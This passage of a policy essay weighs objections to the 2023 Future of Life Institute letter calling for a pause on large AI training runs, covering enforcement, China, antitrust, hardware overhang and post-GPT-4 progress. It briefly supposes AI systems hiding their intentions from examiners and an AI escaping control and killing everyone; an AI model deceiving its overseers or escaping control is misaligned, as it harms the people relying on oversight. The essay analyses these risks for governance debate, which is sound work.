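Some people refused to sign because of the letter's safety standard, whatever they thought of the pause. One of them commented in *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The commenter did not believe that any audit or protocol could prove future AI "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and mocked the demand for such proof, but would have signed a narrower letter that asked only for the pause.

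If the companies later said that their protocols met the standard, a signer who objected would be contradicting the letter, and the companies would have good reason not to trust his public statements again.

Another participant pointed out that the letter said "at least" six months. If nobody found adequate protocols in that time, the pause could continue, so someone who doubted that such protocols existed could sign and in effect support an indefinite halt. The commenter admitted misreading the letter but, after thinking it over overnight, still refused to sign, mainly out of distrust of the role it gave governments.

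The reply is correct about the wording, but the commenter's first reading was natural. "At least" sets a minimum but doesn't say what happens after it. The letter also called on experts to develop *and implement* the protocols during the pause, which suggests that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thought they could. FLI then made the matter less clear by describing the request in its FAQ as a pause "for 6 months", without "at least", while its April policy paper called for a pause until the laboratories had their protocols.

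FLI's Anthony Aguirre gave the strictest version in October 2023, in a comment on Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right*, which defended company rules for stopping under stated conditions. Aguirre wrote that the pause in the letter should not end until developers had shown that the risk was gone, and that reducing the risks of the next generation of systems "may not even be possible". On this reading, the letter was much closer to Yudkowsky's position than he had acknowledged, because both halts would last until somebody solved the safety problem. Only Yudkowsky, however, had told readers that this might take thirty years.

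The economist Robin Hanson saw little risk from general AI and opposed the letter. According to Mowshowitz, Hanson also observed that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety". Yudkowsky would have accepted the point and asked for the indefinite pause. It was more awkward for most of the letter's signers, because they had endorsed a standard that might never be met while asking for six months, which made the pause sound temporary.

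How far Hanson was right depends on the system and on how strictly one reads the standard. A developer who had to rule out every serious harm from a widely used product would probably never finish, but ordinary testing can sometimes satisfy the weaker OECD rule that the Future of Life Institute cited in its footnote. An easier way to show that a system is safe is to show that it is too weak to do great damage. Someone in the LessWrong discussion suggested that tests of a model's abilities could already show that it was safe in this way, although tests of its alignment could not. Testing abilities might have allowed a modest successor to GPT-4 to meet the standard, but it would not work for the superhuman AI that Yudkowsky feared, which would be powerful by definition.

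Mowshowitz proposed a narrower rule that would have let developers build a powerful system once they were certain that they could contain it and that it posed no existential risk. They would also have had to publish risk assessments before release. He wanted robust checks showing that a model was nowhere near the dangerous thresholds, but did not require mathematical proof. Under this rule, developers would not need to show that a model wouldn't put people out of work. They would still need certainty about the hardest question, and Yudkowsky did not think anyone knew where those thresholds were. Another person in the LessWrong discussion thought the standard was debatable but that pausing for six months to debate it was "entirely sane". FLI could have asked for a pause for that purpose, and the commenter who wanted a narrower letter would have had less to object to.

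### Where Yudkowsky and Soares stand now

Yudkowsky and Soares still want a halt, and they now expect it to last longer. Their institute, MIRI, reported in its 2024 strategy update that neither thinks humanity should attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They want people to pursue ways to enhance human intelligence first. Stewart (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, announced that the institute would seek government agreements to stop frontier development "for a very long time". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a position paper co-written with Yudkowsky and Soares, would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. Yudkowsky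 and Soares made the same case in their bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and Soares again called for immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026). He still welcomes partial steps while criticizing them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes him calling the July 2026 statement by laboratory staff progress, but "still softpedaling".

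## The objection that a pause could not work

Most of the letter's opponents in business and policy thought a pause of any length would fail, because companies would ignore it, rivals would exploit it, governments would mishandle it, or competition law would forbid it. These objections cannot all apply to the same pause. If no company stops, for example, no company loses its lead by stopping, and nobody has made an illegal agreement. Critics sometimes had in mind a voluntary pause by a few laboratories, sometimes an American law, and sometimes a worldwide halt.

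### Companies would not comply, and nobody could check

In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation with Meta's Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng said that asking laboratories to slow down did not seem "practical or implementable" while companies and countries were competing to build such a valuable technology. He would have supported more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding, which do not require companies to stop competing.

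Bill Gates said he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should (Pringle, 2023, *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman mocked the idea that a letter could make every human being stop. Hoffman had also co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI, which had just raised $1.3 billion from backers including Gates (Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*). Both men therefore had money in a company that a pause might have held back.

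FLI had asked AI laboratories to stop, not every human being. Mowshowitz replied to critics that at most four organizations could exceed GPT-4 within six months and that they could simply agree not to, so the first step needed no law. This answers Hoffman and most of Gates's question, but not Ng, who doubted that even a few fierce competitors would agree. Mowshowitz also overstated his case when he wrote that nobody was suggesting political enforcement of this step. FLI had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories failed to act quickly, as happened.

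John Villasenor, who teaches engineering, law and public policy at UCLA, argued in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by Brookings in April 2023, that the US government had neither the staff nor the equipment to check compliance with a compulsory pause. He expected it to resort to asking companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and thought officials would struggle even to list who had to certify. Unless a whistleblower came forward, he argued, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to get and have few uses, but data and computing power, he wrote, are easy to get and have endless lawful uses.

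Villasenor was right about the lawful uses, because an inspector who finds thousands of chips running cannot tell from the outside whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. But computing power on the necessary scale was hard to get, as FLI's policy paper pointed out, so there would have been few suspects. A whistleblower was also more likely than Villasenor implied, because a company could hardly hide such a run from its own engineers. The company also could not sell the finished model during the pause without revealing the violation, though it could have the model ready when the pause ended.

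Researchers have worked on the inspector's problem since. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which appeared in the same month as the letter, proposed a check in three steps:

- Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on.
- The developer keeps enough records to prove which training run produced each snapshot.
- Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up an unmonitored stock.

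*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent verification methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. It concluded that states could eventually verify limits on large-scale development, but that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the tools. Villasenor's objection was therefore sound for a pause that had to start in 2023, but it is weaker for one that governments have years to prepare. A realistic trial, in which a company hides a forbidden training run in a working data center and inspectors try to find it, would do much to settle whether verification can work.

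The critics correctly predicted that the companies would carry on, and they blamed competition. FLI's own president, Max Tegmark, gave a similar explanation, telling The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped. Nobody can check those private conversations, but the leaders' later public statements fit his account. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day. Hassabis later said he had refused to sign the 2023 letter because the whole world, including China, would have had to pause, and nobody could have monitored it.

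It is much easier for AI companies to agree in public on a pause than to carry one out. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock market listings that might break records, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Ng's claim about competitors could be tested only if there were a written limit and one of the companies could make a great deal of money by breaking it.

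### China would not stop

Of the pause's critics, Geoffrey Hinton is the hardest to accuse of complacency. In May 2023 he said AI was an existential risk close enough to need very hard work immediately, but in the same interview he called a pause "utterly unrealistic". Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, also reports that he told CNN China would not stop if the United States did. Hinton wanted development to continue, with comparable resources spent on making AI safe.

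Hinton gave varying reasons for not signing the letter, though China is the one often cited. He had also said that he did not want to criticize companies publicly while he worked at Google. Asked about the speed of AI in early 2024, he said his key reason was that slowing down would not solve the problem, according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. He thought people should concentrate on working out how to make AI benevolent. He also thought that slowing down was not feasible, and gave an American example. People at OpenAI, he said, had tried to slow things down in a situation slanted entirely toward safety, "and profits still won". MIT Sloan quotes him making the same point about Google and Microsoft, which he said nobody could stop from competing under capitalism. His view of China was one case of his general belief that competitors do not stop.

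Others relied more on the argument that China would not pause. The investor Daniel Petre, quoted in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), said there was "no way" that the Chinese or Russians would stop even if American companies did. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank usually friendly to big technology companies, wanted the United States to speed up.

The fullest version of this objection from think-tank staff is the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, by Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, Adam Thierer of R Street and Chris Meserole, who directed the AI initiative at Brookings. All three had just served on an AI commission assembled by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group. *Stop the AI Pause* argued that a unilateral halt would erode democracies' advantages over authoritarian competitors, and recalled that the Soviet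 Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead. That treaty had no system of inspection, so the example is a good argument against trusting a rival's promise but a much weaker one against the "verifiable" pause that FLI requested. In March 2023, however, FLI could not point to any working means of verification, so a pause that began at once would have depended on that kind of promise.

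FLI's main answer was that six months was too short for anyone abroad to catch up. That depends on the size of the American lead, which changes. By the compute estimate FLI used, OpenAI was far enough ahead in 2023 that a six-month halt probably would not have let a Chinese company overtake it. By July 2026, freely downloadable Chinese models were closing the gap, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so the same unilateral pause would now be riskier.

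The size of the lead can be measured by comparing the dates on which American and Chinese models reach the same results on the same tests. It is harder to find out whether China would join a pause. Hinton and Petre were confident that it would not, but neither cited a Chinese refusal, and the only real way to find out is to make a specific offer that includes inspections of both American and Chinese data centers.

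### What a pause does to the leader's advantage

Some people who took AI risk seriously worried that OpenAI would use up its lead over less careful American companies by pausing, and would have none left when caution mattered more.

Suppose that Company A has just finished a model at the level of GPT-4 and that Company B, working at the same speed, will get there in eight months. If a pause forbids both of them to train anything more powerful for six months, A has to stop, but B can carry on without breaking the agreement because it is still below the limit. When the pause ends, A's lead has shrunk from eight months to two.

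With a lead that long, it doesn't matter whether the pause binds B. It does if A starts only four months ahead, because B then reaches the limit two months before the pause ends and either waits there or passes A.

| A's lead at the start | After a six-month pause that binds both | After a six-month pause that binds only A |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | A leads by 2 months | A leads by 2 months |
| 4 months | A and B are level | B leads by 2 months |

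So if every company complied, B could not overtake A, but it could narrow A's lead. Stopping each company at its current level would have preserved the lead, but FLI explicitly let smaller developers keep training smaller models.

The example exaggerates A's loss, because A would keep working during the pause. Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to keep improving its data and methods. He was not confident that OpenAI led in the ways that mattered most, and he thought a lead that six months could seriously reduce was not worth much anyway.

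He also pointed out that the whole objection assumes the leading company would later give up some of its lead, at the right time, to stop and test a dangerous system. Otherwise the lead does not help safety. Call the chance of that happening *p*, and suppose that a month of caution then is worth *k* times as much as a month now. In the eight-month case, the pause gains six months of caution now and gives up six later months that A would have used with probability *p*. It does more harm than good only if *p* × *k* is greater than 1. If *p* is one in five, a later month has to be worth more than five times as much as a month in 2023 for the pause to do more harm than good.

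Someone who thought GPT-4's immediate successor would be harmless could easily accept that figure. The calculation also assumes that B is careless. If B would be just as cautious as A, losing the lead would cost A's shareholders money but do very little harm to the public.

The evidence on *p* is mixed. Axios reported that laboratory staff acknowledged in their July 2026 statement that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which suggests that *p* is low. But OpenAI paused some of its own training that summer after a security failure, so *p* is not zero. The best guide to *p* would be a record of how long each leading company has held back a model for safety reasons while a rival was close behind.

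### Governments would act badly or never lift the halt

Ng thought that only governments could enforce a pause and that they should not try. He wrote on Twitter that having governments pause technologies they do not understand would be anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy" (Fortune, 2023). In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) again argued that a voluntary pause was unworkable and that a compulsory one would do even more harm.

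In the same conversation with Ng, LeCun accepted government regulation of products but not of research and development. He then described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development rather than research, and said that stopping product development was "a question". By his own distinction, a government could perhaps restrict the training runs that worried FLI.

The economist Tyler Cowen was more worried that a pause would never end. In *The permanent pause?* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asked whether regulation worked well even in simpler fields, and how well the signers expected Congress to handle the next debt ceiling crisis. He recalled an old Washington saying that nothing in politics is so permanent as the temporary. In *By Pausing AI, We’d Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), he argued that merely announcing a voluntary pause would attract the attention of Congress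 and regulators, and that politicians could extend it indefinitely because nobody had said what proof would allow training to resume.

Mowshowitz objected that Cowen was treating a request to a few companies as if it were a government program. He also thought that if regulators needed a long time to prepare, they should start early. He agreed that regulation often fails to do what its supporters want, and that government enforcement strong enough to work would be dystopian and would protect the leading companies. But he argued that the initial six-month pause did not need government enforcement.

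In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) gave a better reason to expect an extension, because it does not require a low opinion of politicians. Nobody can strictly prove that a new AI system is safe, since the system might hide its intentions even from a careful examiner. If the law demands such proof, companies will not be able to supply it in six months, and the moratorium will continue by default. People who fear for their jobs or like things as they are may then help to keep it going. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger would welcome an indefinite pause, but the prospect is a serious objection for the many signers who expected the laboratories to go back to work. It follows directly from FLI's demand for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt".

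Villasenor, by contrast, expected confusion as the six months ran out. Some people would want to extend the moratorium and others to lift or replace it, and companies would not know whom to hire or what to build. He also doubted that the government could impose a moratorium. No federal or state body had clear authority to do so, and opponents would immediately challenge a moratorium in court, even one passed by Congress. He thought there was a good though untested argument that the First Amendment protects training a model on lawfully obtained data. If he was right, an American moratorium was more likely to be in litigation for its full six months than to become permanent.

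An episode in 2026 bears on both Ng's fear and Cowen's. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safety restrictions. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that officials and companies had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be before it raised an alarm. One person familiar with the dispute thought that a shared standard might have prevented the controls altogether.

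This lasted less than three weeks, so Cowen could not cite it as a temporary measure that became permanent, though Ng could fairly cite it as a government acting before it knew what it was looking for. It is only one case, and it concerned finished models whose paying customers noticed when the models disappeared. A halt to training would not take a product away from customers, so there would be less pressure to lift it. The American government's pause on funding some gain-of-function research, a field FLI had named as a precedent, is a closer comparison. It began in 2014 and ended more than three years later. A law with a fixed expiry date and a written test for resuming would answer much of what Cowen and Barnett said, provided that a developer could pass the test.

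### What the professional bodies proposed instead

The British Computer Society, a professional body with more than 67,000 members, called a pause unrealistic and "asymmetric" in *Helping AI grow up without pressing ‘pause’*. It argued that some companies, criminal groups and whole countries, possibly including the United Kingdom, would not take part. The point about countries is reasonable, but the one about criminals is weak because no criminal group could have trained a successor to GPT-4 in 2023.

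The BCS also argued that a pause would delay work on climate change and the diagnosis of disease. It had read the letter as asking for a halt to all AI research and development, which FLI had expressly ruled out. *Navigating AI Risks*, a newsletter for policymakers, correctly described the letter as dealing with the largest language models and not affecting most AI systems. Villasenor suggested that the world might lose language models that improve education and give more people access to legal help. These were better examples because those uses might benefit from a more powerful model.

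Instead of a pause, the BCS proposed independent audits, closely monitored use and "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It admitted that AI had no accredited auditors or certification schemes yet, and that the technical standards they would need were at least 12 to 18 months away. Setting up its alternative would therefore have taken at least two to three times as long as the proposed pause. FLI could have used that as an argument for waiting. The BCS would have answered that current systems were not dangerous enough to justify it. In June 2023 the BCS invited signatures for a public statement that AI was a force for good, and more than 1,370 people signed.

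Orrell, Thierer and Meserole thought that existing law could address most of the problems AI posed. Civil rights and consumer protection laws already covered algorithms, agencies could recall defective products, and governments could develop new tools "as actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". This approach is sensible for a biased hiring program, but it offers little protection against the disaster that worried Hinton, because a recall could not undo it.

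Nineteen current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a separate letter that did not mention a pause. They wanted governments to fund research on large models, encourage risk assessment and regulate applications of AI. They asked companies to give university researchers access to their models and to share information about their safety work. The AAAI letter is good evidence of what the field's senior figures could agree on, but the omission of a pause does little to show that they opposed one. Bart Selman of Cornell, a former AAAI president, signed it, and the Future of Life Institute also lists him among the prominent signers of its own letter calling for the pause.

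### An agreement between competitors might be illegal

Few people raised competition law in 2023. Mowshowitz met someone at a gathering who insisted that companies could not legally agree to a pause, or put anything ahead of their core business. Mowshowitz called this "simply false" and said that if it were true, it would be a very strong argument for regulation. He was right that a company may slow down its own work, but agreements between competitors are much riskier. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a classic example is a promise between rivals to offer customers less than competition would produce. Good intentions are not always a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

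Huamani reports that Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that it would help if the US government would mediate "or at least enable" discussions between the laboratories, though officials would not need to take part. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought the laboratories would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

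Six days after the essay appeared, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They say the agreement began with the employees' statement in July.

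According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. Their case is therefore compatible with a government moratorium, but not with a voluntary pact between companies.

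The plaintiffs' evidence has a gap because, as Stan notes, they built the complaint from public statements. Several executives can say on the same day that the industry should slow down without having promised one another anything. The pause that FLI requested would have given such plaintiffs a much better case. It was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, which would have made it a definite agreement with known parties and a stated limit on what they could build. This weakens the reply that the first step needed no law. The laboratories could have paused without one, but a law would have protected them, because obeying a moratorium is not a conspiracy.

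Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the companies need special protection. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also doubted that a waiver was necessary, but for a reason more favorable to the companies. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argued that they already had several lawful ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety as ordinary cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

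The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. They could share test results or adopt a common safety standard and still compete freely. A promise not to train a more powerful model for six months would limit competition, so its legality most needs a clear answer. The companies could submit a written proposal to the Justice Department for business review, and the department would say in advance whether it intended to challenge the agreement. Subscribers could still sue after a favorable reply, so only a court or Congress could fully settle whether the agreement was legal.

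## The objection that large training runs were the wrong thing to limit

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wanted dangerous AI to come later but refused to sign the letter, thought FLI was wrong to choose large training runs as the activity to stop. If he was right, the pause could have failed even if every company had obeyed it.

### More research instead of more scale

Byrnes distinguished research, which finds new methods, from scaling, which applies known methods with more chips and data. He thought, though he was not sure, that progress toward artificial general intelligence in 2023 depended mainly on research, and that scaling would matter most later. A company that could not scale would still have its researchers, its chips and its reasons to compete. Byrnes expected it to look for ways to get more capability out of the compute it could still use. The pause would then speed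 up research, which he most wanted to slow down.

Suppose a company has 100 people working on scaling and 100 on research. A six-month pause moves 50 of them from scaling to research, where they are as productive as their new colleagues. Research goes 50% faster for six months, so the company gains three extra months of research. When the pause ends, the company starts the large run it had postponed and keeps its new methods. If research was the bottleneck, dangerous AI arrives up to three months sooner than without the pause. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who are good at running thousands of chips are not always good at inventing algorithms, and because researchers learn a lot from large runs.

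Byrnes also thought campaigners paid too much attention to the release of AI products. If an AI escaped control and killed everyone, he expected it to be one that nobody had deliberately released. He preferred to talk to AI researchers, who might switch to alignment or at least stop publishing methods that others could build on. He accepted that the letter might do some good as practice, as a message or by discouraging investment, but he did not think these benefits outweighed the extra research.

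Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, declined to sign for a related reason. According to Mowshowitz's 2023 survey, she did not expect language models to lead to general AI. She thought they were a distraction that made general AI less likely, even allowing for the money and attention they attracted. On that view, a pause would free talented people from work on a dead end. Mowshowitz agreed that anyone who believed this should not call for a slowdown in language models.

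Byrnes needed only the weaker claim that research was the bottleneck, and his objection has held up better than hers. Yudkowsky had already become less confident that language models would not lead to superintelligence after seeing what GPT-4 could do. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's models had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Language models may still lack some necessary ingredient, but it is now hard to argue that work on them diverted people from powerful AI.

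### Hardware overhang

Matthew Barnett, who later argued that a moratorium might never end, criticized the letter partly because of hardware overhang, the computing power that builds up while nobody is allowed to use it for large training runs. During a halt, chip makers keep improving their chips, and companies keep buying them to serve customers. When the halt ends, the first company to resume can train a much larger model than the last one trained before it.

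To see how much the length of the pause matters, assume that the largest training run a company can afford quadruples every year, and that better methods double the efficiency of training each year. The second figure has some support from small experiments. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined typical training recipes and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than a doubling every year.

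| Length of halt | Jump in compute when it ends | Jump including better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 times | about 2.8 times |
| Two years | 16 times | 64 times |
| Four years | 256 times | 4,096 times |

Without a halt, a company that trained a new model every six months would also reach 4,096 after four years, but in eight steps of about 2.8 times each. People would see seven weaker models on the way, find out what went wrong with them and adjust. After a four-year halt, they would get the whole change at once. In this example, the most powerful model arrives at the end of the fourth year either way. The halt would remove the warning that weaker models provide, but it would also mean that for four years nobody has anything more powerful than the model at the start.

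The jump in compute after a six-month pause would be small by the industry's standards. FLI used an estimate that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. If compute quadruples every year, a pause would have to last about three years to produce a jump that large. Mowshowitz also did not worry about overhang from a six-month pause, though he thought it was a real danger if developers paused for much longer and then somebody resumed. He added that the alternative was for everybody to race at full speed.

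Overhang is therefore a weak objection to the six-month minimum the letter requested, but a serious one to a halt of several years, unless the halt also limits the stock of chips. Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down large computing clusters would do that. Even without such a measure, the table probably overstates the jump, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them. If the largest run they could afford only doubled each year, compute would jump 16-fold after a four-year halt, not 256-fold. A regulator could also make the jump more gradual by raising the limit in steps instead of removing it all at once.

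The problems Byrnes and Barnett describe would make each other worse. During a pause, spare chips would accumulate while researchers, with no large run to prepare, improved the methods they would later use on those chips.

### Altman's reply and the runs a pause would have stopped

At an MIT event in April 2023, Sam Altman said the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and he called an early version of the letter that had claimed otherwise "sort of silly". In May he told a Senate committee that the company had no plans to start in the next six months.

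Altman said OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised important safety issues the letter had left out. He had an obvious interest in dismissing the letter, but his complaint had some substance. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, had much the same worry. He saw little chance that a GPT-5 would do something terrible during training, and was more concerned about what people might achieve by connecting it to other software. OpenAI had announced plug-ins for GPT-4 within two weeks of releasing the model, and nothing in the letter would have delayed them.

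If Altman was telling the truth, OpenAI could have accepted the pause without delaying its next flagship model. That makes it harder to argue that the pause would have ruined OpenAI. It also weakens the case for the pause, since the company most people had in mind was not about to start the kind of training run FLI wanted to stop.

The models that came after GPT-4 give some idea of whom the pause would have affected. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores on an index that combines many tests into one number. The table shows the scores of GPT-4 and some of the models that later passed it, with the range in which each true score probably lies.

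| Released | Model | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, April version (OpenAI) | 127.3 | 116.7 to 129.5 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 128.3 | 117.9 to 130.6 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 132.3 | 125.2 to 134.0 |
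| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 135.2 | 129.7 to 139.7 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |

No model on Epoch's list passed GPT-4 for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus did so by less than one point. The first model whose whole range lies above GPT-4's is o1, released 21 months after GPT-4.

These are release dates, but the pause would have applied to training, which happens months earlier. The clearest case is Google's Gemini, which a pause from April to October would probably have interrupted. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2023 that it was still in training. The largest version, Gemini Ultra, is not on Epoch's list, but Google announced it that December and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most tests. The end of the pause may well have overlapped with the training of Claude 3 Opus, since Anthropic said that the model's training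 data ran to August 2023. OpenAI said that GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, which suggests that most of that training came after a six-month pause would have ended.

The pause would probably have delayed Google and perhaps Anthropic, but barely affected OpenAI. Critics had worried about nearly the opposite, that OpenAI would lose its lead. Even the effects on Google and Anthropic are uncertain, because neither company has published how much compute it used and FLI never set a threshold. Their models were also about as capable as GPT-4, which was already on sale. Delaying them by six months would have had little direct effect on safety, though it might have eased competition while the companies discussed their protocols.

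### Why limit training at all

Byrnes and Altman pointed to activities that might matter more than large training runs. The best defense of FLI's choice is that nobody knew how to limit those activities. Few organizations can manage a large training run, and Mowshowitz thought every later step was easy by comparison. He saw little hope of controlling what people built on a model like GPT-4, and almost none for a model like Meta's Llama, which outsiders already had on their own machines.

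Anyone who can send requests to a language model could get around most of a ban on plug-ins, for example, by writing a short program that lets the model search the web or run code. Mowshowitz thought a few narrow rules, such as keeping language models away from people's unread email, might help with short-term risks, but he did not expect them to matter much for long-term progress.

Research is even harder to police. An inspector can find a data center but cannot tell from a researcher's notes whether an idea will make models twice as efficient. Byrnes relied on persuasion, but competitors can ignore it and nobody can verify its effect.

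All this shows only that training was the easiest thing to limit. If a company can get the same capability in another way, even a well-enforced limit on training fails. Progress in the years since the letter gives some evidence of how easily companies can do that.

### What drove progress after GPT-4

Developers build a modern language model in two main stages. They first pretrain it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for doing well at tasks. OpenAI's o1 was an early "reasoning model", one trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

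Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage of training went. At each point in a text it has not seen, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, the loss is the average of −log *p* over the text. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss figures in late 2026. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's post, gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's capability index. Epoch AI's scores are very similar.

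| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The base models of GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 14 or 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored about ten points lower. On a smaller scale, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

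GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, so OpenAI's pretraining had improved very little by the time of o3, two years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. A limit on pretraining set at GPT-4's level would not have applied to most of that progress.

Progress also sped up in those years. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, traced this to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 and sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. OpenAI's progress therefore sped up while its pretraining was almost unchanged.

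This is close to what Byrnes feared, but no rule had caused it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread. It might have developed reasoning models just as quickly if the larger runs had gone well. The record shows that a company can make rapid progress without better pretraining. Byrnes's argument also requires that blocking large runs speeds up a company's other research, and there is much less evidence for that.

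FLI's proposed measure, total computation, also covered reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If a regulator had counted both, a company that kept using more compute for reinforcement learning would eventually have reached the limit. The letter also referred to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which plainly describes o1 however OpenAI made it. A model like o1 can fall below a compute threshold, but a regulator can apply a threshold based on ability only after somebody has trained and tested the model.

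Pretraining then became important again, so anyone who had decided in 2025 that it no longer mattered would have been wrong within a year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) took the figures as support for the view in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The groundbreaking mathematics came from a model with a loss of about 0.76, far below GPT-4's.

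The new speed may itself be a case of overhang. gw notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's leading explanation, which gw does not present as established fact, is that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the methods it had accumulated in the meantime, and then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. If so, two years of difficulty ended in a sudden jump, much as Barnett's argument implies would happen after a halt of that length. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

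Byrnes was right, then, that a company could make a lot of progress without better pretraining, and FLI was right that more powerful pretrained models would have new abilities. A lasting limit might have blocked the 2026 advances in pretraining, but one that expired in 2023 would at most have delayed them.

### The 2026 proposal to limit perplexity

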